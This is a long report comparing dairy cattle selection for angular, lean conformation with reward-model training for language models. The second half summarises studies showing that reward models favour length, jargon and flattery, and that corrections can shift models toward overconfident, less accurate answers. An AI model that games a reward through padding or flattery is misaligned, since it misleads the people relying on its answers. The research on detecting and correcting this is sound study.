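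The two methods give equal results because the calculation assumes each animal has only its own record. Pregnancy rate had a heritability of 0.039, so a cow's own record has a correlation of √0.039, or 0.20, with her true genetic merit for fertility. Her lowest condition had a heritability of 0.416 and a correlation of 0.31 with fertility, which gives √0.416 × 0.31, also 0.20. For a bull with 200 daughters, direct records would have a correlation of about 0.81 with his merit for fertility. The correlation for his daughters' condition could not exceed 0.31, however many daughters the staff scored. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because errors in the evaluations weaken that correlation. Condition is therefore most useful for animals with few fertility records, as Dechow found for dairy form.

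Selecting for fatter cows can also reduce milk yield. In Italy, where classifiers began scoring body condition in 2007, the genetic correlation between condition and milk yield was −0.39. If breeders raised condition by one genetic standard deviation and ignored milk, yield would fall by 0.39 of a genetic standard deviation. They could avoid most of this loss by selecting on both traits. Among cows of equal genetic merit for milk, condition still varies 92 percent as much as in the whole population (√(1 − 0.39²) = 0.92), so breeders can find many fatter families that milk well.

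In Wallonia the conflict with milk was weaker, with a correlation of −0.13 between the evaluations for lowest condition and milk. The correlation with the region's index for type was −0.39, which Bastin and colleagues attributed mainly to dairy character. Breeders who selected for condition would therefore have lowered their animals' official index, partly because it rewarded a leaner look. Bastin and colleagues suggested a compromise, based on how cows regain flesh after their lowest point, that kept 85 percent of the gain in fertility and had almost no conflict with the overall index.

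Cameras could eventually replace some of this scoring. At the federation's workshop in April 2026, German and American researchers showed how to assess conformation traits and lameness from images, but the methods were still being researched. A camera system trained on classifiers' scores could also reproduce their habitual errors, such as mistaking a broad cow for a fat one.

### Dairy form in the American indexes

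Dechow and colleagues accepted some credit for dairy form in a cow's final score but recommended a negative weight for it in breeding goals. They accepted the credit because dairy form goes with higher milk yield. Breeders choosing bulls have direct evaluations of yield, so they do not need this clue.

They expected most commercial farmers to accept this because fertility is worth more to them than a final score. Condition added almost nothing to the prediction of fertility, but they thought some farmers would still rather select for it than against dairy form, because farmers already knew the condition score and its method seemed less likely to change. The federation's repeated changes to angularity suggest they were right about the method.

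In 2005 Holstein Association USA gave dairy form a negative weight in its Total Performance Index (TPI), its overall ranking of bulls. *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility* attributes this to concern about thin cows. The review suggests that past selection for dairy character may have done more harm than selection for milk alone, because fertility has a stronger genetic link with body condition than with milk yield. In Dechow's figures, dairy form had the closest genetic link with days open, followed by milk yield and then body condition. This supports the review's suspicion about dairy character but not the reason it gives. The harm also depends on how hard breeders selected for each trait.

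The current TPI has no separate weight for dairy form. Alta Genetics (2026), which sells bull semen, lists the weights from April 2026 as 38 points out of 100 for protein and fat together, 13 for fertility, 11 for the udder composite, 8 for type, and 6 for feet and legs. The association's latest change moved five points from fat to protein, which Farms.com's *Holstein USA Updates TPI® And Breeding Tools* (2026) attributes to demand for protein.

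The separate negative weight on dairy form was important to Dechow's proposal because TPI includes type as PTAT, so any credit for dairy form in the final scores of a bull's daughters also raises his TPI. Without the negative weight, TPI slightly rewards dairy form through type and penalizes it only through fertility and other traits.

Net Merit, the American industry's index of lifetime profit, may also give angular cows a small advantage. It penalizes body weight because heavier cows need more feed. Geneticists estimate weight from linear scores, and in 2016 they revised the formula to include dairy form. The Bullvine's *Another Step Towards Higher Efficiency* explains that a cow with low dairy form is heavier than her frame suggests. The new formula separates heavy cows from light ones more clearly. A bull rated +1.0 for body weight should now have daughters 40 pounds heavier than average,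 compared with 24 pounds under the old formula.

The index counts the more angular of two cows with the same frame as lighter and cheaper to feed. That is reasonable for feed costs, since a thin cow has less body to maintain. But a low weight can also mean that she has used up her reserves, which the index has to account for through its separate entries for fertility and health.

### The Holstein Conformation Composite

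In August 2026 Holstein Association USA made a new rating, the Holstein Conformation Composite (HCC), official. It is an alternative to PTAT for breeders who want a moderately sized cow that lasts. The association uses 18 linear traits and sets a best value for each, measured from the breed average. A bull loses points in proportion to the square of his distance from that value, so a bull twice as far away loses four times as many points.

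The best value for dairy form is +1.0, more angular than average, with a weight of 4 percent. The best value for stature is −1.5, with a weight of 15 percent. If the penalty is the weight times the squared distance from the best value, an average bull loses 4 points for dairy form (4 × 1²) and about 34 points for stature (15 × 1.5²). A bull at +3.0 for dairy form loses 16 points for that trait (4 × 2²).

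The composite therefore still favours some angularity, but it sets an upper limit, which the judging manuals' phrases for dairy character do not. However, this limit moves with the breed average, whereas a target tied to a fixed degree of openness or fatness would not. If breeders reached +1.0 and the association then reset the average to zero, the same formula would favour another step towards angularity. Graham and Bewley point out that the ideal values change over time for this reason, and the association's committees may revise them.

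The composite's best bulls may not sire thinner cows, even though dairy form has a positive weight. The association set the weights to allow for correlations between traits, and it gave strength, which is associated with fatness, a best value of +1.5 and more than twice the weight of dairy form. Breeders' experience also shaped the ideal, so the preference for angularity may partly reflect their taste.

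Graham and Bewley give correlations for 4,375 available bulls. A positive correlation means that bulls with a higher PTAT or HCC tend to have daughters with more of the trait.

| Trait | Correlation with HCC | Correlation with PTAT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of productive life | 0.22 | −0.42 |
| Survival on the farm (livability) | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| Pregnancy rate | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| Conception rate | 0.13 | −0.35 |
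| Milk yield | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Net Merit | 0.13 | −0.43 |

Among these bulls, selecting for PTAT is associated with lower fertility and shorter lives in their daughters, while selecting for HCC is associated with slightly better results for both. The negative correlations for PTAT may overstate the conflict in the breed as a whole, because the sample leaves out bulls whose daughters have both poor looks and poor fertility. A semen company may sell a bull whose daughters are good in only one of these traits, but it has little reason to sell one whose daughters are poor in both.

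The composite is also a weak guide to fertility. Its correlation of 0.12 with daughter pregnancy rate accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation between bulls in that rate, which breeders can look up directly. The composite is mainly useful to breeders who want to select on conformation anyway. They can still use PTAT, which has a correlation of only 0.15 with the composite.

### Limits for height and fatness

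Breed officials have been more willing to limit height than leanness. After the unified score card changed in 2009, Holstein Association USA began to penalise two-year-olds taller than 59 inches or shorter than 53. According to The Bullvine's *Holstein Association adjusts classification scorecard*, the association wanted a more uniform breed that would fit farm buildings.

Holsteins still outgrew the association's old stature scale, probably in part because breeders kept selecting for high, wide rear udders. In May 2026 the association added a sliding penalty for cows above an ideal height of 60 inches. Height suits this kind of rule because classifiers can measure it and stalls have a fixed size.

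Caraviello and colleagues tested a similar rule for thinness in a 2006 study described in *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*. They set a minimum condition score, on a five-point scale, of 3.0 from two months before calving to one month after, 2.5 for the next five months, and 2.75 after that. One trained evaluator scored 8,036 cows on 63 large farms. As the share of a herd below the minimum rose from 15 to 45 percent, the share of cows pregnant within 150 days of calving fell from 80 to 52 percent.

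Badly managed herds may have both thin cows and poor fertility, so thinness may not explain the whole difference. But the rule shows that an evaluator can judge a cow's condition relative to her stage of lactation in a single visit. Judges using the American score card are also expected to do this, but the card gives no figures.

Results from a well-managed Wisconsin herd also suggest that setting a minimum condition score makes more sense than always preferring fatter cows. Conception rates rose most steeply among the thinnest cows, from 31 percent at a score of 2.25 at breeding to 36 percent at 2.5 and 40 percent at 2.75, but reached only 42 percent at 3.0 or 3.25.

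### Selecting on fertility itself

Since 2003, American breeders have been able to choose bulls by daughter pregnancy rate. Bulls differ widely in this trait even though its heritability is low. *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*, published a few years later, reported a difference of 7.2 percentage points between the best and worst available Holstein bulls, or about 29 days open per lactation. At the time, pregnancy rate made up 5 to 7 percent of the total weight in the main American indexes.

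The genetic decline in fertility levelled off around 1994, when the agriculture department began to publish evaluations for productive life. These rewarded fertility indirectly because they credited a cow with no more than ten months per lactation. A cow that calved regularly could therefore earn more credit than one that gave milk for a year and a half without conceiving. The timing does not prove that these evaluations stopped the decline, but the change came about a decade before TPI penalised dairy form, and while the formula for young bulls' productive life gave dairy form a positive weight.

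Ag Proud reported that American breeders have improved both milk and fertility since 2003. Pregnancy rates also depend on management. Many herds use hormone programmes to time insemination without waiting for a visible heat. These programmes can get more cows pregnant without changing their genes, and can hide inherited differences in how soon cows come into heat. The review therefore called for fertility evaluations to account for them.

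Selecting directly for fertility makes a penalty on dairy form less necessary, especially once a bull has many daughters with fertility records, much as milk records had made credit for an angular look nearly redundant. Dechow and colleagues examined 19 newly proven bulls that had about twice as many daughters with dairy form scores as with fertility records. Including dairy form raised the reliability of these bulls' fertility evaluations by 0.06 on average. With equal numbers of both, and with the parents' evaluations included, the gain would be at most 0.023. The association could therefore drop the negative weight on dairy form from TPI with little loss, provided TPI gave fertility enough weight.

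The credit for dairy form that remains in the final score still works against fertility. In TPI, type has a weight of 8 and a correlation of −0.29 with daughter pregnancy rate among available bulls, so its expected effect on pregnancy rate is 8 × −0.29, or about −2.3. The fertility index has a weight of 13. If it measured pregnancy rate perfectly, selection on type would cancel about 18 percent (2.3 ÷ 13) of the index's effect on pregnancy rate. This estimate is rough because the fertility index combines several traits and the correlation among available bulls may be too strong. The estimate also includes everything that affects the final score, not just dairy form.

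Fertility is only part of the problem with angular cows. The Danish studies linked dairy form with metabolic disease and foot trouble, and selecting for pregnancy rate would not necessarily reduce either. TPI's health index has a weight of just 2.

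## Superficial features rewarded in the training of language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a problem that dairy farmers had before milk recording. For most questions, nobody can directly measure how good an answer is, so developers collect judgements of answers and train the model to write what people would judge favourably. Several studies have found that this training can also reward length, formatting and flattery.

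### From comparisons to a trained model

The process starts with pairs of answers to the same question. A person, or sometimes another language model, picks the better answer, though not every pair in the public collections records such a choice. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes one widely used collection of about 77,000 pairs. In one part of it, the builders took the "chosen" answers from a model trained to follow instructions and the "rejected" ones from a cruder model.

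Developers then train a reward model, usually an adapted language model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. For scores of 2 and 1, that probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

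Finally, developers train the language model to score well. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a common method, GRPO, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. The language model writes several answers to each question, and the reward model scores them. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Another term in the formula stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

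Training can begin to reward a superficial feature at the first step, when people choose between answers. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, people's choices in public collections favour the longer answer 56 to 63 percent of the time. Longer answers often contain more information, so they may be better, but the choices alone don't show whether people wanted the information or the length.

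Training can magnify a mild preference. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, and the reward model can use only length to predict their choices. The best-fitting gap between its scores for long and short answers is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.4. Now suppose the language model writes four equally good answers, two short ones that score 1.0 and two long ones that score 1.4. Subtracting the average, 1.2, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.2, gives the long answers +1 and the short ones −1. If people had chosen the longer answer 90 percent of the time, the gap would be 2.2, but the results would still be +1 and −1. When answers are equally good, a weak preference for length therefore changes the model as much as a strong one. Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect.

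Li and colleagues trained small models with a general-purpose reward model that often gave longer answers higher scores. Readers found the trained models' answers long and wordy. GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, still rated one of these models among the best they had trained, probably because language models used as judges also favour length.

### Changing one feature at a time

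Longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways, so counting people's choices can't isolate the effect of length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore varied one feature at a time: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions. They told GPT-4o to rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature and leave the rest alone, then to rewrite the new version to weaken the feature again. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effect of rewriting would be present in both.

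Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so the researchers, who knew what the study was about, judged those pairs themselves. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models also judged them.

The reward models gave the structured answer the higher score in 89.5 percent of pairs. People liked structure about as much, and the models' choice differed from the majority's in only about 15 percent of these pairs, so the study has better evidence of error elsewhere. The models' preference for lists is a fault only if lists look organised without helping readers.

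The results for length and jargon are clearer. The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7 percent. The reward models favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9 percent. With about 90 usable pairs for each feature, the margin of error on people's figures is roughly 10 points, so chance does not explain these gaps. The two kinds of automatic judge differed on flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it less often than people did, while the commercial models chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

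People rejected the longer version in two-thirds of these pairs, although they usually prefer the longer answer in ordinary collections of comparisons. This is probably because longer answers usually contain more information, whereas the rewriting here added little except words. The comparison only suggests this explanation, since the readers and questions also differed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time, and the answers they chose tended to contain more jargon. That could explain why the reward models favoured jargon more than the people in the experiment did. The training data explains the preference for length less well, because length had almost no correlation with people's choices in the sample. That preference may come from other features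 that go with length, or from the language models on which developers built the reward models.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward models by training them further on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. A joint correction for length, jargon and vagueness cut the preference for longer answers from 60.1 to 45.2 percent and for jargon from 47.5 to about 23 percent. It lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9 percent. Separate corrections for structure and flattery slightly increased disagreement with people, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, though both increases could be due to chance. There was little to correct, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

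### A length penalty and overconfident answers

RewardBench measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, but a language model trained on the corrected scores will write answers outside that set. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction can pass such a test and still do harm, because training may push the model less toward the corrected feature and more toward others that correlate with it.

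They showed this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. During training, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
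| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

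Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging. A model can shorten an answer by dropping words such as "probably", and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But the experiment does not show that greater confidence reduced accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left out details or steps that helped the model answer correctly. The strongest penalty was also severe. Cutting 34 tokens reduced it by 2.7 points, and under the standard formula an answer with a 2.7-point lead has a 94 percent chance of being preferred.

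The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of answers from other sources cannot rule out such a shift, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. An invented example based on its mathematics shows why. Suppose a reward model gives equal credit for length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy matters. If each feature is measured in standard deviations and the pull towards the starting model has a strength of 1, removing the credit for length shortens the answers by one standard deviation and changes each of the other features by the negative of its correlation with length.

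If a model's longer answers tend to be less confident (−0.5) and more accurate (0.3), the correction raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 0.3. If another model's longer answers are no more or less confident but tend to be less accurate (−0.5), the same correction raises accuracy by 0.5 and doesn't change confidence. The test can't distinguish the two cases because the reward model and the test answers are the same in both, so developers have to examine what the trained model writes.

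Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence that a correction had worked without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth's group retested the method. Twelve others tracked too few other features, although they found that the models' own answers improved. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction affected the quality of the models' own answers.

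### What later corrections cost

Wang and colleagues estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs of chosen and rejected answers affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones in different styles. They then gave more weight to the pairs that reduced errors and less to those that increased them, and retrained the model. For 5.3 percent of the pairs, the weight came out negative, so they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

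In the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4 percent, which is below chance, to 56.6 percent. In the easy part, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent. On a separate test, RewardBench 2, it fell from 77.4 to 76.0 percent.

The corrected reward model is less accurate on easy pairs because it no longer uses style as a clue. Suppose style favors the right answer in 60 percent of ordinary pairs and the wrong one in 40 percent. The expected change in the model's accuracy is then 0.6 × −14.0 + 0.4 × 14.2, or −2.7 points. It could still be better for training, because a language model trained on the original reward model could raise its score by adding length and formatting without improving its answers.

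The correction also lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the easy part of the safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their method had given these pairs less weight, partly because the chosen answers were long, but the pairs also taught the reward model not to favour needless refusals. Restoring the pairs' normal weight reduced the drop to 13.3 points.

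In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited six finished reward models to suppress the internal signals linked to formatting. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on easy ones. A cruder method, subtracting the average internal difference between formatted and plain answers, also removed information about content, and overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent, not far from guessing.

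*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edited only the last step of the reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The method used separate corrections, prepared in advance, for length, confidence, flattery and other features, and limited how much each could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data. For each new set of answers, it then chose which corrections to combine. Accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias, averaged over five reward models. These tests concentrate on biases such as favoring length or formatting, so the gains on ordinary pairs would probably be smaller.

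Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the answers.

| Model and reward | Quality (1 to 10) | Needless wordiness | Flattery | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Trained on original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
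| Trained on edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained on original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained on edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both models became wordier and more flattering with the original reward. The edited reward reduced flattery to below its starting level, and quality was about as good or better. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of test because it examines the trained models' own answers. But Claude did not rate confidence, the feature that rose under the length penalty, and a language model judge may have its own biases.

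### Likenesses with dairy judging

The comparison between these papers and the cattle studies is this report's own, not a finding of either field. Neither group of studies mentions the other's subject.

Sharp withers in cows and long answers from language models both began as useful clues, of about the same strength. In Atkeson's Michigan herds, dairy character had a correlation of 0.36 with milk yield. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a buyer who always picked the higher-scoring of two cows would get the better milker about 62 percent of the time. Similarly, people choose the longer of two answers in 56 to 63 percent of pairs. However, milk was what the farmer wanted, whereas a person's choice between answers is only a judgement of their quality.

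Milk records later made a cow's angular, thin appearance nearly redundant for predicting her yield. Language model developers can similarly reward correctness directly when answers can be checked, as in mathematics problems. They have no equivalent of milk records for advice or essays, so, unlike breeders, they still need a judge to rate the responses.

In both cases the judge may record an overall impression. American classifiers probably let the thinness of the whole cow influence a score meant for her ribs. A person comparing two answers also chooses a whole answer, usually without recording why, so the reward model must infer which features mattered. Holstein breeders have published weights for the final score, even if classifiers in the 1960s departed from them. A reward model has no such list, so researchers have to test it to find out which features it rewards.

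Selection then applies the same judgement many times. One popular bull can pass his build to thousands of daughters, and one reward model can score every answer a language model writes during training. As in cattle classification, collecting more comparisons averages out individual mistakes but not a preference most judges share.

In Lamparth's mathematics, confidence and accuracy change in proportion to their correlation with length. This resembles a correlated response in breeding, such as Holsteins growing taller when breeders select for high udders. The closest parallel in cattle breeding to the length penalty is Net Merit's penalty on body weight, which may slightly favour thin cows.

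Wang's results also fit the distinction Dechow and colleagues drew between scoring a cow and setting breeding goals, because a feature that helps identify the right answer can be a poor training target.

### Differences from cattle breeding

Breed associations deliberately wrote leanness into their ideal, and they can revise the text, as the international federation did with angularity. Reward models came to prefer padded answers without anyone writing that preference down. Li and colleagues told their models to be concise, and the answers were still wordy. Developers have no written ideal to revise, so they have to change the training data, the reward or the reward model itself.

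Breeding for thinness harms the cows themselves through the physiology they inherit, whereas an overlong or overconfident answer from a language model harms the person who relies on it. Developers can also return to a copy of the model saved before training, while breeders need several generations to reverse a change in a breed.

Measuring the harm to cows took decades and required records from many daughters of each bull, and researchers still could not produce two cows that differed only in their withers. With language models, Bharadwaj's group could change one feature of an answer and compare the versions directly, and Lamparth's group could test a model as soon as training ended. But these quick tests cover only what researchers choose to measure. The 30 papers in Lamparth's survey include no measurements of confidence in the trained models' answers, and American dairy farmers likewise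 had no central record of disease.

Breeders also selected Holsteins directly for milk, so geneticists still can't separate the effect of that selection from the effect of judges' taste. Lamparth and colleagues, however, could vary only the length penalty, so they know it caused the loss of accuracy in their experiment.
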